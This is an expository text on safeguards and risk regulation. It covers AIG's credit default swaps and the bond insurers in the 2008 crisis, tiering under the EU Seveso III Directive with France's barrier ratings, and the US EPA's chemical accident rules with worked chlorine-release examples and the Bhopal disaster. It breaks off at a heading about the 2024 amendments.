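The European loans performed well. On average, AIG had to pay on a pool of company loans only after losses exceeded 24.7% of the pool, while the historical loss rate was 0.01%. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) reports that AIG recorded a $379 million fall in the value of these swaps for 2008, or 0.1% of the amount insured. A seller can record such a loss before any default, because when default becomes more likely, new protection becomes more expensive and the seller is still committed at the old, lower price.

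AIG's large losses came from two other businesses. Its life insurance companies lent bonds in return for cash, and AIG invested much of that cash in mortgage-linked securities, losing about $21 billion. It lost more than $30 billion on a separate set of credit default swaps that insured securities backed largely by American property loans.

Those mortgage-linked swaps required AIG to post more collateral if the insured securities lost value or AIG's own credit rating fell. By Friday 12 September 2008, the buyers had demanded $23.4 billion in total. Rating agencies downgraded AIG the following Monday, and the total rose to $32 billion, of which AIG had posted less than $20 billion. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York gave AIG an $85 billion loan facility the next day. At that point, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel, AIG had posted less than $500 million on the swaps for European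 banks.

A test for correlation between the guarantor and the insured loans would probably not have ruled out these swaps, since AIG's troubles had little connection to mortgages in Denmark or company loans in Germany. The weakness was that dozens of loan pools at many banks depended on one guarantor, so AIG's failure for any reason would have removed all the protection at once. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards. The swaps also carried some general wrong-way risk, because a market panic could bring down AIG and make it nearly impossible for the banks to raise the capital they would then need.

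### The capital relief that depended on AIG

On 1 October 2008, the Panel estimated, AIG's swaps were giving banks $16 billion of capital relief on $249.9 billion of loans. The largest buyer, the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, had about $3.5 billion of relief. The Panel estimated Danske's relief at $2.1 billion, but Danske said the correct figure was about $770 million.

The difference probably comes from the risk weights. The Panel's total is 6.4% of the insured amount, which is correct only if every loan had a risk weight of 100%. Basel I gave most home mortgages a weight of 50%, so insuring them reduced the requirement from 4% to 1.6%, a saving of 2.4% of the insured amount. That is $773 million on Danske's $32.2 billion, almost exactly the bank's own figure. If the whole portfolio had the same mix of mortgages and company loans as at the end of 2007, the total relief was closer to $12 billion than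 $16 billion.

Losing the relief would not have left every bank short of capital. Even by the Panel's higher estimate, Danske's tier 1 ratio (core capital as a share of risk-weighted assets) would have fallen from 10.0% to 8.8%, still above the international minimum of 4%.

The rescue left the swaps in place and the buyers kept their relief, so nobody found out what would have happened at the other banks without it. European regulators might have demanded new capital immediately or allowed the banks to operate below the requirement for a time. Staff at the New York Fed noted the second possibility before the rescue but did not consult their European counterparts. The reason, according to a draft memo from October 2008, was "To avoid shouting 'Fire!' in a crowded theater". The swaps therefore went through the crisis without a recorded failure, although AIG could not have honored them without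 public money.

### The bond insurers

The bond insurers had traditionally guaranteed the debts of American cities and states. During the mortgage boom they also began to guarantee collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities backed by pools of other debts, in this case often slices of mortgage securities. According to *Counterparty Credit Risk Management in the US Over-the-Counter (OTC) Derivatives Markets* (2011), a study by ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, they took over this market after AIG withdrew at the end of 2005.

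Nearly all of these insurers had AAA ratings, but they had little capital compared with what they had guaranteed. When mortgage securities fell in value in 2007, market prices soon implied losses far larger than the insurers could pay. ACA, a small insurer with an A rating, failed first. It announced that autumn that its equity would be wiped out.

This was a much clearer case of wrong-way risk than AIG's European business. As a CDO lost value, the bank's claim on the insurer grew. The insurer had sold the same protection to other banks on similar securities, so all the claims grew together and the insurer became less able to pay any of them.

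The insurers' AAA ratings also delayed warning of trouble, because insurers with that rating could generally refuse to post collateral. Some contracts required collateral only after several downgrades, when the sudden demand could ruin an already weak insurer.

In ISDA's example of how a bank recorded the damage, the bank holds $5 billion of insured CDOs whose value has fallen to $3 billion, so its claim on the insurer is worth $2 billion on paper. If the bank judges that the insurer's weakness has removed three-quarters of that value, it must deduct $1.5 billion from its earnings.

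From 2007 to 2010, 12 large banks took about $54 billion of such charges. Merrill Lynch took $13.5 billion, more than a third of its equity at the end of 2006. Royal Bank of Scotland took $12 billion and UBS took $7.8 billion.

These are estimates of lost value rather than final cash losses, and the banks might have recovered part of the $18 billion still on their books at the end of 2010. But the sample leaves out some banks with heavy losses. Euromoney's *Credit default swaps* lists a $4.7 billion write-down at the Canadian bank CIBC by March 2008, about 60% of the $7.9 billion of protection it had bought from the monolines.

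The guarantees still had some value. In 2009, UBS cancelled $6.6 billion of claims in return for roughly $2 billion. ISDA says the banks would have lost even more without the insurance. This is true of banks that already owned the securities when they bought protection, but less convincing for CDOs that banks created or kept because a AAA guarantee was available.

### What regulators changed

A bank can lose money on a weakening guarantor long before the guarantor defaults. Accountants capture this with a credit valuation adjustment (CVA), which the Basel Committee defines as an adjustment to the value of a set of trades for the risk that the other party will fail to perform. In simplified form,

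CVA = value of the claim × chance that the other party defaults × share lost if it does.

Suppose a bank has a $2 billion claim on an insurer that has a 10% chance of defaulting, and the bank would lose 60% of the claim in a default. The credit valuation adjustment (CVA) is $120 million. If the chance of default rises to 50%, the CVA becomes $600 million and the bank has lost $480 million, although the insurer is still in business. Basel III added a capital requirement, known as the CVA charge, for losses of this kind.

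The simple formula understates the risk if the claim tends to be largest when the insurer is weakest. If the claim would be worth $4 billion when the insurer defaults, the first CVA should be $240 million, twice the original figure. Basel III partly addresses this by requiring banks that model their own exposures to use data from a period of market stress.

The CVA charge would not have solved the problem with AIG's European swaps, because Article 382 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation exempts from it credit derivatives that a bank uses to lower the risk weights of its loans. For those derivatives, the main defence is the tests that a guarantor must pass before the bank gets any credit for the guarantee.

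American regulators tightened those tests after the crisis. Their 2013 capital rules list the institutions, such as banks, that can be "eligible guarantors". Any other company qualifies only if it has investment-grade debt and its creditworthiness isn't positively correlated with the credit risk of the loans it guarantees. It also can't be an insurer whose main business is credit protection, and the rules specifically name monolines in this exclusion.

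The bond insurers' trade association, AFGI (2013), objected that a blanket exclusion could harm American banks. The FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, left the definition unchanged in its April *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2014) because it believed that guarantees from these types of firm "can exhibit wrong-way risk". Three months later, however, the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2014) no longer required banks that calculate capital with their own models to apply the test, except to securitisations.

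Banks also have to look for wrong-way risk themselves, and some have done so badly. Archegos, a private investment firm, defaulted in 2021 and cost its banks billions of dollars. The Basel Committee (2024) referred to "long-standing industry weaknesses" when it issued new guidelines on such exposures. In the current version, *Counterparty credit risk* (2026), the Committee asks banks to examine how a client's default would be linked to what the client owes them. If a client won't disclose as much as its level of risk warrants, the bank should demand more collateral, set lower limits or refuse the business.

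### Whether anyone could have seen the correlation

One objection to correlation tests is that correlation becomes visible only after a crisis. American house prices had not fallen sharply nationwide for decades, so the data before 2007 gave little sign that so many mortgage securities would fail together. AIG also disclosed little. McDonald and Paulson found that its 2006 annual report gave a total of $483.6 billion for its credit default swaps but no details, and AIG first publicly disclosed its mortgage-linked swaps in August 2007.

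The objection is much weaker for the bond insurers. A bank that knew an insurer guaranteed mortgage securities for many banks could tell, without statistics, that the insurer would be in trouble if mortgages went bad. It needed to ask what would happen if house prices fell nationwide, which ISDA lists among the scenarios dealers should have tested. AIG's decision to stop insuring such securities shows that someone in the market had noticed the decline in lending standards.

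The American exclusion of monolines follows this reasoning, as it depends on a guarantor's line of business and not on an estimated correlation. But such a rule would not have excluded AIG, because Banque AIG was a regulated bank and its parent was a large insurer with many lines of business. A limit on the total protection that banks could buy from one guarantor would have been more useful, although a regulator could enforce it only by adding up the swaps of banks in several countries. By late October 2008, the New York Fed had still not tried to do this with European regulators.

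### Synthetic risk transfers

Banks still buy protection to reduce their capital requirements. In a synthetic risk transfer, a bank keeps a pool of loans but pays investors to take part of the losses. The investors often deposit cash at the start. If they deposit $80 million to cover the first $80 million of losses on a $1 billion pool, the bank has the money even if the investors later go bankrupt. This removes the weakness in AIG's swaps, which depended on AIG's ability to pay, but some of the risk stays in the banking system if the investors borrowed the cash from other banks.

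An insurer usually promises to pay instead of putting up cash, so the bank again depends on the insurer's ability to pay. *Strengthening Financial Stability through Insurance based Credit Risk Transfer* (2025), published by IACPM, a trade association of credit portfolio managers, attributes American regulators' reluctance to accept insurers in these deals to memories of the monoline bond insurers' failure. It also reports that the regulators are re-examining their position. In comments to the Federal Reserve in 2026, the industry continued to press for a wider definition of eligible guarantor.

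IACPM's main evidence comes from a similar programme at the government-backed mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Their regulator found that insurers helped to stabilise that market during the Covid-19 pandemic, and decided to rely on them more. But the pandemic was a weak test of whether insurers can pay, because government support for borrowers kept mortgage losses low.

The Basel Committee's January 2026 guidelines on exposures to trading partners in general are also relevant to these deals. They include insurers among the firms whose borrowing could threaten financial stability, and warn that competition between banks can drive "a race to the bottom" in the collateral they demand. An insurer with several lines of business would be safer than a monoline, but if many banks relied on the same insurer without collateral, they would be exposed to it much as AIG's customers were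 in 2008.

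## How European law sets a chemical site's tier, and what a safety report earns

The Seveso III Directive sorts chemical sites into tiers by the quantity of dangerous substances they hold, so an operator's safeguards count mainly in the safety report. There, they can affect whether an upper-tier site may operate and what others may build around it.

The tier determines how much the operator has to do. Operators of all covered sites must notify the authority of their dangerous substances, take "all necessary measures" against major accidents and adopt a written policy for preventing them. Upper-tier operators must also produce the safety report and an internal emergency plan, and give the authorities the information they need to plan for an emergency outside the site. Inspectors visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least once every three years, unless the authority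 has set a different schedule based on a systematic appraisal of the hazards.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) counts 11,059 covered sites in 2022, about 43% of them upper-tier. Germany had 34% of the total and France 11%. The Umweltbundesamt's figure of more than 12,000 dates from before the United Kingdom left the EU. The United Kingdom had the fourth-largest number of sites.

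### Finding the tier

The operator first lists every dangerous substance on the site, including waste, intermediate products and anything that could foreseeably form if a process went out of control. The site is the whole location under the operator's control, so two tanks at opposite ends count together. For each substance, the operator takes the largest quantity likely to be present at any one time, so a tank that is usually half empty counts at the fullest level expected.

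The operator then compares these quantities with two thresholds. The European Union sets them in tonnes for classes of substance and for 48 named entries. If a named substance also belongs to a class, the named thresholds apply. Some examples are:

| Substance or class | Lower tier from | Upper tier from |
|---|---|---|
| H1, the most acutely toxic substances | 5 t | 20 t |
| H2, other acutely toxic substances | 50 t | 200 t |
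| Flammable gases | 10 t | 50 t |
| Chlorine | 10 t | 25 t |
| Phosgene | 0.3 t | 0.75 t |
| Petrol, diesel and similar fuels | 2,500 t | 25,000 t |

If no single substance reaches a threshold, the operator applies the summation rule. It divides each quantity by its threshold and adds the results:

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … ≥ 1

Here q is the quantity of a substance and Q is its threshold. The operator calculates the sum once with the upper thresholds and once with the lower ones, and the site is in a tier if the sum for that tier is 1 or more.

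Suppose a site holds 15 tonnes in class H1 and 60 tonnes in class H2. Both quantities are above the lower thresholds, so the site is at least lower-tier. Neither reaches the upper threshold, but the sum is

15/20 + 60/200 = 0.75 + 0.30 = 1.05,

so the site is upper-tier. To return to the lower tier, the operator would have to cut the H2 stock to less than 50 tonnes or the H1 stock to less than 14. Putting a second wall around every tank would leave the sum at 1.05, because the formula has no term for a safeguard.

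The operator calculates separate sums for health, physical and environmental hazards, and a site is in the upper tier if any sum reaches 1. A substance that is both toxic and flammable goes into two sums, but the sums are never added together.

### The narrow exceptions

The 2% rule lets an operator ignore a substance when calculating the total if the quantity present is no more than 2% of the relevant threshold and is stored where it can't set off a major accident elsewhere on the site.

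Suppose the operator in the example cuts the H2 stock to 49 tonnes, which lowers the sum to 0.995, but also keeps 0.4 tonnes of chlorine for treating water. The chlorine adds 0.4/25 = 0.016, raising the sum to 1.011. Because 0.4 tonnes is less than 2% of chlorine's upper threshold, which is 0.5 tonnes, the operator can leave the chlorine out of the sum if it is sufficiently isolated. The site is then lower-tier, so a borderline site's tier can depend on its layout.

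The exception applies only to calculating the tier. The European Commission's *Directive 2012/18/EC* (2016), a set of answers to national authorities that has no official legal standing, explains that an upper-tier site's safety report must still mention these small stocks and say why they aren't a major hazard.

Article 4 of the Directive sets out how a substance can be exempted entirely from the rules. The European Commission assesses whether the substance could in practice cause a major accident, under normal conditions or reasonably foreseeable abnormal ones. It considers the substance's physical form, its inherent properties, the maximum concentration if it is a mixture and, where appropriate, its containment and "generic packing". A national government can start the process by sending the Commission its evidence, but an individual operator cannot. Even if the assessment is favourable,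 the European Parliament and the Council must change the law before the substance is exempt.

Packaging also affects the thresholds for some explosives, including many consumer fireworks. The thresholds are 50 and 200 tonnes for explosives in their approved packaging. If someone unpacks or repacks them, the thresholds fall to 10 and 50 tonnes unless the operator shows that the hazard hasn't increased.

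The high thresholds for petrol come closest to a general credit for safeguards. The European Commission attributes them to the highly standardised technology and safety systems for petroleum products, and to lawmakers' wish to keep small petrol stations out of the rules. Many of these fuels are toxic to aquatic life, and without their own entry some would reach the lower tier at 200 tonnes instead of 2,500. Lawmakers gave this credit to the whole industry in advance, so a station with badly maintained equipment benefits as much as a well-maintained one.

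### What the safety report has to show

The safety report has five purposes. The operator must demonstrate that:

1. its accident-prevention policy and the management system behind it are in effect;
2. it has identified the possible major accidents and taken the necessary measures to prevent them and limit their consequences;
3. the design, construction, operation and maintenance of the equipment linked to those hazards are safe and reliable enough;
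4. it has drawn up an internal emergency plan, and supplied what the authorities need for the external one.

The fifth purpose is to give the authority enough information to decide what others may build near the site.

Safeguards matter most for the second and third purposes. An operator can point to a dike to show that it has limited the consequences of a spill, and to test records to show that a shut-off valve is reliable. The Directive doesn't prescribe a value for either safeguard. According to the European Commission, it also doesn't require the operator to estimate how likely each accident is, provided the report describes the conditions in which the accident could occur. National law can set stricter requirements.

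Before construction or operation of a new site begins, the operator sends the report to the authority, which examines it and tells the operator its conclusions. If the measures against major accidents are "seriously deficient", the authority must prohibit the site, or the deficient part of it, from operating. If the operator has only missed the deadline for a report, the authority may prohibit operation or choose a milder sanction. Operators can appeal against a prohibition.

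Authorities seldom use this power. The European Commission reports that nine countries prohibited 67 sites from operating between 2019 and 2022, or 0.6% of all sites. The other 18 countries reported no prohibitions. The difference probably reflects national practice as well as safety, because each country largely decides for itself what justifies a closure.

The operator must review the report at least every five years, after a major accident, when new facts justify it, and before any planned change that could significantly affect the hazards. Between reviews, inspectors check whether the report matches conditions on the site. This matters because a valve that worked when the operator wrote the report can seize up a year later. Inspectors visited about 65% of upper-tier sites at least once a year in 2019–2022, down from 69% in the previous period. The remaining sites were on schedules based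 on a hazard appraisal.

### What a good report earns

A satisfactory report allows the site to operate, but the site stays in the upper tier and the operator keeps writing reports and admitting inspectors. The authority can grant some relief within the tier. If it concludes from the report that an external emergency plan is unnecessary, it can waive the plan, giving its reasons. According to the European Commission, the most common reason is that the effects of an accident would stay inside the site boundary or pose no risk to health or the environment. A safeguard that keeps a spill on the site can help the operator make this case.

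Most upper-tier sites still need an external plan, a safeguard that the law requires authorities to test at least every three years. But in 2022, 21% of existing plans had gone untested for longer. Countries mostly blamed the Covid-19 pandemic, though some also cited a lack of staff or money.

The report can also influence land-use decisions. EU law requires national planning policies to take account of the long-term need for "appropriate safety distances" between covered sites and homes, public buildings and, as far as possible, major roads. The law sets no distances in metres, so how much a safeguard can shorten them depends on the national method. A dike that shrinks a spill can shorten the distance if planners look at how far an accident could reach, but a valve that makes a spill rarer can do so only if they also look at probability.

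### How France counts safety barriers

France requires the operator to rate each possible accident by its probability, as well as its severity and how fast it develops. It reformed its rules in 2003, after the 2001 explosion at the AZF fertiliser plant in Toulouse. The environment ministry set out the main instructions in its *Circulaire du 10 mai 2010* (Ministère de l'Écologie, 2010), which it sent to the prefects, the state's regional representatives.

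Accidents fall into five probability classes, from A for the most likely to E for the least. Class A covers accidents expected more than about once in 100 years. Each further boundary is ten times lower, so class E covers those expected less than once in 100,000 years. A safeguard, which the French rules call a barrier or a risk-control measure, receives a confidence level based on how many classes it can lower an accident's probability. A level 1 barrier can lower it by one class, or a factor of about ten, and a level 2 barrier by two.

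A barrier must be independent, effective and fast enough before it gets a level. Ineris' *Évaluation des performances des barrières de sécurité techniques et humaines* (2009), a leaflet from the French public institute for industrial risks, presents these tests in that order. If a barrier fails any of them, the assessor either leaves it out or recommends improvements. Ineris sells such assessments to operators, and the leaflet names BP France and Rhodia among its clients, so the firm seeking credit can also be the assessor's customer.

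The Ministère de l'Écologie limits the credit for safeguards that rely on people. A check by the worker who runs the process normally earns at most level 1, while a check by someone else can earn level 2. Once something has gone wrong, any human response is limited to level 1, because people make more mistakes under stress. If a barrier combines equipment with a human action, it gets the level of its weakest part. The response time must include the gap between inspection rounds, because a worker who checks a tank every four hours may take four hours to notice a leak.

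An operator also may not count the same safeguard twice, a rule much like the one for bank collateral. Past accident rates usually come from sites that already had safeguards, so an operator who starts from such a rate must check that the rate doesn't already reflect the safeguard it wants to count.

Suppose a tanker arrives with more liquid than a storage tank can hold once in 50 years, which puts the event in class A. The worker in charge checks the free space before each delivery (level 1), and a sensor automatically closes the inlet valve if the tank gets too full (level 2). The estimated frequency of a spill is

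0.02 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00002 a year,

or once in 50,000 years, which is class D. If the sensor only sounds an alarm and the worker has to close the valve, the second barrier falls to level 1. The estimate becomes once in 5,000 years, which is class C. Even that may be too favourable, since both barriers now depend on the same person. The ministry warns that poor training or panic could make one worker fail at several tasks, which would be a common-cause failure.

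The class matters for the land-use plan around the site, which can restrict building and lead to the purchase of existing homes. The Ministère de l'Écologie's *Circulaire du 03/10/05* (2005) lets planners leave a class E accident out of the plan if its rating meets one of two conditions. The rating can depend on a passive safeguard, such as a dike, which works without human action, power or moving parts. Otherwise, it must depend on at least two technical safeguards, and the accident must stay in class E if any one safeguard fails. A prefect can propose other criteria where these don't fit. The ministry repealed this circular in 2010 but said the replacement collected existing rules and added no new instruction.

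If the operator in the example adds another independent automatic valve at level 2, the estimated frequency falls to once in 5 million years, one-fiftieth of the upper limit of class E. The spill still fails the second condition and stays in the plan, because the failure of one valve would return the estimate to once in 50,000 years, or class D. The operator would need a further barrier of at least level 1 to remove the spill from the plan.

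This condition guards against the failure of one barrier, but a flood or cyberattack could disable both valves together. The Cour des comptes, France's court of auditors, says one limit of these studies is that cybersecurity requirements do not depend on the level of risk.

Safeguards earn no such credit in French emergency planning. The external emergency plan has to consider every accident that remains physically possible, however unlikely. Firefighters therefore prepare for the spill even if planners have ignored it when deciding where people may build. This makes sense, because a plan that omits an accident won't help if the safeguards against it fail, whereas keeping homes out of reach of every conceivable accident could empty a large part of a town.

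The method gives operators a reason to spend effort on calculations, but the ministry warns that studies must not take priority over reducing risks and maintaining the equipment. Inspectors examine the operator's study before the prefect decides. Criteria published in the Bulletin officiel in 2005, since repealed, noted that officials could judge acceptable risk differently from the operator.

### For and against tiers based on quantity

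The main advantage of a quantity threshold is that operators have little room to dispute it. An inspector can check the tier from a list of substances and the capacity of the tanks, without judging valve quality or staff training. Inspections also continue if the safeguards decay, as with the varnish workshop that stays in its class.

The accident figures give this approach limited support. Countries published 87 events for 2019–2022, including 62 major accidents. Most of the 87 happened at upper-tier sites, which are fewer than half of all covered sites. But one criterion for reporting an accident is that it involved at least 5% of the upper-tier quantity, and accidents at sites with large stocks are more likely to meet it. The European Commission also treats the low number of accidents as evidence that the Directive works, but it does not compare covered sites with similar sites outside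 the rules.

The main objection is that a quantity threshold ignores good engineering. An operator with 20 tonnes of an H1 substance in modern double-walled tanks is put in the same tier as one with 20 tonnes in corroding drums. The better operator can still benefit through the safety report, but has to write one first. Supporters can reply that the tier rewards keeping less of the substance, which is more dependable than a safeguard because chemicals that aren't on the site can't leak there.

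Smaller stocks don't always mean less risk, however. An operator that halves its stock but uses the same amount each year may need twice as many deliveries. Some of the risk can then move to road and rail transport outside the site, which the Directive doesn't cover.

Operators also have a reason to stay just below a threshold. An operator with 19.9 tonnes in class H1 and nothing else in the health sum avoids the safety report, although the hazard is practically the same as at 20 tonnes. The summation rule limits this by counting substances together. The European Commission gives the example of a company with 4 tonnes each of ethylene oxide and propylene oxide, which both have a lower-tier threshold of 5 tonnes. The sum is 4/5 + 4/5 = 1.6, which is above 1, so the site is covered. Exceeding a threshold briefly also counts, and a warehouse can't exclude goods by calling them "transit storage".

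Summing each kind of hazard separately leaves another gap. A site with 18 tonnes in class H1, 45 tonnes of flammable gas and 180 tonnes of a substance highly toxic to aquatic life could have a sum of 0.9 for each kind of hazard, and so be lower-tier. A site with 20 tonnes in class H1 and nothing else would be upper-tier.

The Commission's figures don't show how close sites are to the thresholds, so it is unclear how many operators hold stocks just under one. The upper tier's share of sites has stayed at about 43% since the previous reporting period. This suggests that avoidance isn't growing quickly, but it doesn't rule out a constant amount of avoidance.

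An operator gains less from avoiding the upper tier than from avoiding the rules entirely. A lower-tier operator must still take all necessary measures and admit inspectors. An operator with 4.9 tonnes in class H1 and no other dangerous substances has no duties under the Directive, not even a duty to tell the authority that the stock exists.

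## Passive and active safeguards in US chemical accident rules

The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) rules also start from the quantity of a dangerous substance, but unlike Seveso III, they let some safeguards change a plant's designation. EPA issued these rules, called the Risk Management Program, in 1996. Congress had ordered them in 1990, partly in response to the 1984 gas disaster at Bhopal in India.

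Whether a safeguard can change the designation depends mainly on whether it is passive or active. Under section 68.3 of the rules, a passive safeguard such as a dike functions "without human, mechanical, or other energy input". An active safeguard such as a scrubber, which washes escaping gas with a liquid that absorbs it, needs such input.

### The threshold and the three program levels

The rules cover any process with more than a threshold quantity of a listed substance. For chlorine the threshold is 2,500 pounds, about 1.1 tonnes, while the lower tier of Seveso III starts at 10 tonnes. eCFR's *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (2026), the government's online edition of the rules, defines a single process to include connected vessels and separate vessels close enough for one release to involve them all. An owner therefore can't avoid the rules by dividing the chlorine among small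 cylinders in the same room.

Each covered process belongs to one of three programs. Program 1 has the lightest duties, and section 68.10(j) sets three conditions for it:

1. In the past five years, no release from the process has caused a death, an injury or an environmental clean-up outside the site.
2. In the worst case, the distance to the endpoint is less than the distance to any public receptor.
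3. The owner has coordinated emergency procedures with local responders.

The endpoint is the level of gas, heat or blast below which EPA does not expect serious injuries from a short exposure. Public receptors include homes, schools, offices and parks outside the site.

The owner of a Program 1 process must report the worst case and the accident history, and certify that no additional measures are necessary to prevent harm outside the site. In Program 2, the owner must also run a management system, a prevention programme and an emergency response programme. Program 3 requires a stricter prevention programme. It covers processes that fail the Program 1 test and either belong to one of ten listed industries, such as oil refining, or fall under the federal workplace standard for hazardous processes. Some cross-references in the rules are out of date. For example, section 68.12 still cites the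 Program 1 test as 68.10(g).

### What counts in the worst case

In the worst case, the largest amount in any single vessel or pipe escapes. This scenario applies however unlikely it is, and the owner doesn't have to explain how it could happen. EPA also prescribes the weather conditions. Its *Risk Management Program Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* (1999) assumes a wind of 1.5 metres per second and very stable air, in which a gas cloud disperses slowly. A toxic gas escapes over ten minutes, while a toxic liquid spills at once, spreads into a pool one centimetre deep and evaporates.

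Section 68.25(h) allows the owner to count a passive safeguard in the worst-case calculation if it is "capable of withstanding the release event triggering the scenario" and would still work as intended. A dike qualifies if the tank's collapse wouldn't breach it. The owner can't count an active safeguard there, however reliable it is. For the alternative scenarios, which describe more likely accidents, Section 68.28(d) allows the owner to count both kinds if they would survive the event and still work.

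Distinguishing passive from active safeguards gives some protection against common-cause failure. An earthquake that breaks a tank may also cut the power to the scrubber beside it, but a dike needs no power. For a flammable gas under pressure, even a passive safeguard gets little credit, because the owner must assume that the whole quantity explodes.

Administrative controls, meaning written procedures, also count in the worst-case calculation if they limit how much a vessel holds. If a tank has room for 20 tonnes but a written procedure limits it to 10, the owner calculates a release of 10 tonnes. EPA's *Administrative controls considered when determining worst-case release quantity* gives two reasons: such limits had proved reliable, and counting them would encourage owners to use them. The owner must still include anything workers might add in an emergency or a shutdown. If the empty half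 of the tank is meant to receive the contents of another vessel, the owner gets less credit or none.

This exception is odd because a filling limit works only if people follow it every day, which makes it more like an active safeguard than a passive one such as a dike. French rules limit the credit for such human checks, but EPA gives full credit, so a tank with a half-full limit counts as half full. The second reason is stronger, because storing less of the chemical removes part of the hazard itself.

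### A chlorine release, outdoors and indoors

Suppose a water treatment plant in open country keeps two one-ton cylinders of chlorine side by side. An American ton is 2,000 pounds, so the process holds 4,000 pounds and exceeds the threshold, but the worst case is the loss of one cylinder. If the cylinders stand outdoors, the release rate is

2,000 pounds / 10 minutes = 200 pounds a minute.

If they stand inside a building, EPA (1999) lets the owner multiply the rate by 0.55:

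200 × 0.55 = 110 pounds a minute.

The factor is based on a fully enclosed but not airtight room directly next to the outside air. An interior room may justify a lower factor, while a room whose doors or windows could be open needs a higher one. The owner should take no credit for the building if the release could burst it, or if workers handle the chemical outdoors, such as when moving it between buildings. The test for Program 1 also leaves out the plant's own workers, and a building that holds the gas in may make an accident worse for them.

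The next step is to find the distance to the endpoint. Chemical Facility Security News (2015), a blog, lists the distances that EPA's own software gives for chlorine. In miles, with the matching release rates, they are:

| Chlorine in the vessel | Release rate | Distance to the endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 150 pounds | 15 pounds a minute | 0.8 miles |
| 1 ton | 200 pounds a minute | 3 miles |
| 17 tons | 3,400 pounds a minute | 11 miles |
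| 90 tons | 18,000 pounds a minute | more than 25 miles |

The rate rises about 13-fold from the first row to the second and the distance almost fourfold, so the distance grows roughly with the square root of the rate. On that basis, the building shortens the distance from 3 miles to about 3 × √0.55 = 2.2 miles. If the nearest house is 2.5 miles away, the cylinders belong in Program 2 or 3 when kept outdoors but qualify for Program 1 when kept indoors, provided the owner meets the other two conditions.

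Few plants are that isolated, and EPA notes that processes with toxic gases are unlikely to qualify for Program 1. But a dike can make much more difference than a building. In EPA's example, a tank holds 50,000 pounds of chlorine, kept liquid by refrigeration alone. Without a dike, the owner must assume that it all escapes as gas in ten minutes, or 5,000 pounds a minute. A dike enclosing 275 square feet holds the liquid in a deep pool, which evaporates at 73 pounds a minute. By the same square-root estimate, the distance falls from about 13 miles to 1.8.

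The dike slows the release but doesn't reduce the total. At 73 pounds a minute, the pool would take more than 11 hours to evaporate, and people downwind could breathe the gas for much longer. EPA uses the same table of chlorine distances regardless of duration, because it considers the difference small compared with the other uncertainties.

Those uncertainties are large. Chemical Facility Security News compares two editions of the chlorine industry's guide to estimating how far a release would spread. For a one-ton release, the fourth edition puts the distance to a concentration of 3 parts per million, which is about EPA's endpoint, at 6.7 miles. The sixth edition puts it at 988 feet (0.19 miles). The guide and EPA's software may not make the same assumptions about the release. However, EPA lets an owner use another model if it accounts for the agency's prescribed conditions and the industry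 recognises it, so the choice of model could affect the program level more than the building does.

### Where active safeguards count

An owner in Program 2 or 3 must also analyse at least one alternative scenario for each toxic substance and one for all flammable substances together. Typical examples are a split hose during a delivery and an overfilled tank. The scenario must reach the endpoint outside the site, unless no such scenario exists. The assumed weather is also less hazardous than in the worst case. EPA's manual uses a wind of 3 metres per second and less stable air.

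EPA's *Active mitigation systems (e.g., scrubbers) and alternative release scenarios* applies this to a wastewater plant with a chlorine scrubber. The owner may count the scrubber if it would survive the event that caused the release. Even if the scrubber would keep every release inside the fence, the owner must still document one alternative release scenario. The scrubber therefore shortens the distances the plant reports but doesn't change its program level.

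The alternative distances can still affect people outside the plant. EPA urges communities not to rely on worst-case distances for emergency planning and considers the alternative scenarios a more reasonable basis. A fire service that plans around an alternative scenario with a working scrubber could face a far larger cloud than it prepared for if the scrubber fails. French emergency plans, by contrast, give no credit for safeguards.

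### The failed protections at Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal and started a reaction that overheated the contents. How the water got in is still disputed. Roughly 40 tonnes of toxic gas escaped through a vent and killed thousands of people.

None of the plant's several active safeguards stopped the release. Managers had shut down the refrigeration unit that should have kept the tank cool. The flare tower, which should have burned escaping gas, was out of service because a section of its pipe was missing. The scrubber was on standby, and its capacity was far too small for the flow. Water sprays could not reach the top of the vent.

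This record supports EPA's refusal to count active safeguards in the worst case. The plant had four separate protections on paper, but the same management had neglected or undersized all of them, which made a common-cause failure likely.

Bhopal also casts doubt on the safeguards that EPA does count. By most accounts, the tank held about 42 tonnes although the company's limit was around 30, so the administrative control had failed as well. Methyl isocyanate is a liquid at ordinary temperatures, so under EPA's rules the worst case would be a pool evaporating on the ground. A dike would have shortened the calculated distance but would not have reduced the actual release, because the gas left through the vent. EPA acknowledges that very high process temperatures or pressures could make an accident more severe than it assumes in the worst case.

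### Reliable scrubbers and neglected dikes

Owners of good active systems can object that the rules reward a type of safeguard and ignore its performance. A scrubber that completely stops a chlorine release 99 times out of 100 lets through 1% of the gas on average, whereas a building only slows the leak by 45%. Yet of the two, only the building can move the plant into Program 1.

EPA's position is still defensible, because Program 1 does not require a prevention programme. A scrubber keeps working 99 times out of 100 only if someone services and tests it. If the scrubber qualified the plant for Program 1, the owner would no longer be bound by the prevention programme duties that help keep it reliable.

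The same reasoning counts against giving that credit to a dike. Concrete can crack, and a dike usually has a valve that someone has to close after draining rainwater. Once the dike has moved a process into Program 1, the prevention rules no longer require the owner to maintain the dike. The varnish workshop that drops off the inspector's list raises the same problem, except that a Program 1 process stays registered and its owner still has a general legal duty to operate safely.

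The remaining checks are light. The owner must record what effect the dike should have, review the analysis every five years, and redo it within six months if a change on the site could alter the distance by a factor of two or more. The owner also signs a statement that the information is true to the best of his or her knowledge after "reasonable inquiry", but the credit doesn't depend on an outside inspection.

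The accident history is weak evidence of a dike's condition. If a neglected dike would lead to an injury outside the site once in 100 years on average, the chance of five years without one is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. Giving a bad dike too much credit therefore looks like a more serious error than giving a scrubber too little, because nobody may discover the bad dike until the tank fails. The owner of an undervalued scrubber has to continue maintenance and training that the scrubber needs anyway.

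### The 2024 amendments and the 2026 proposal

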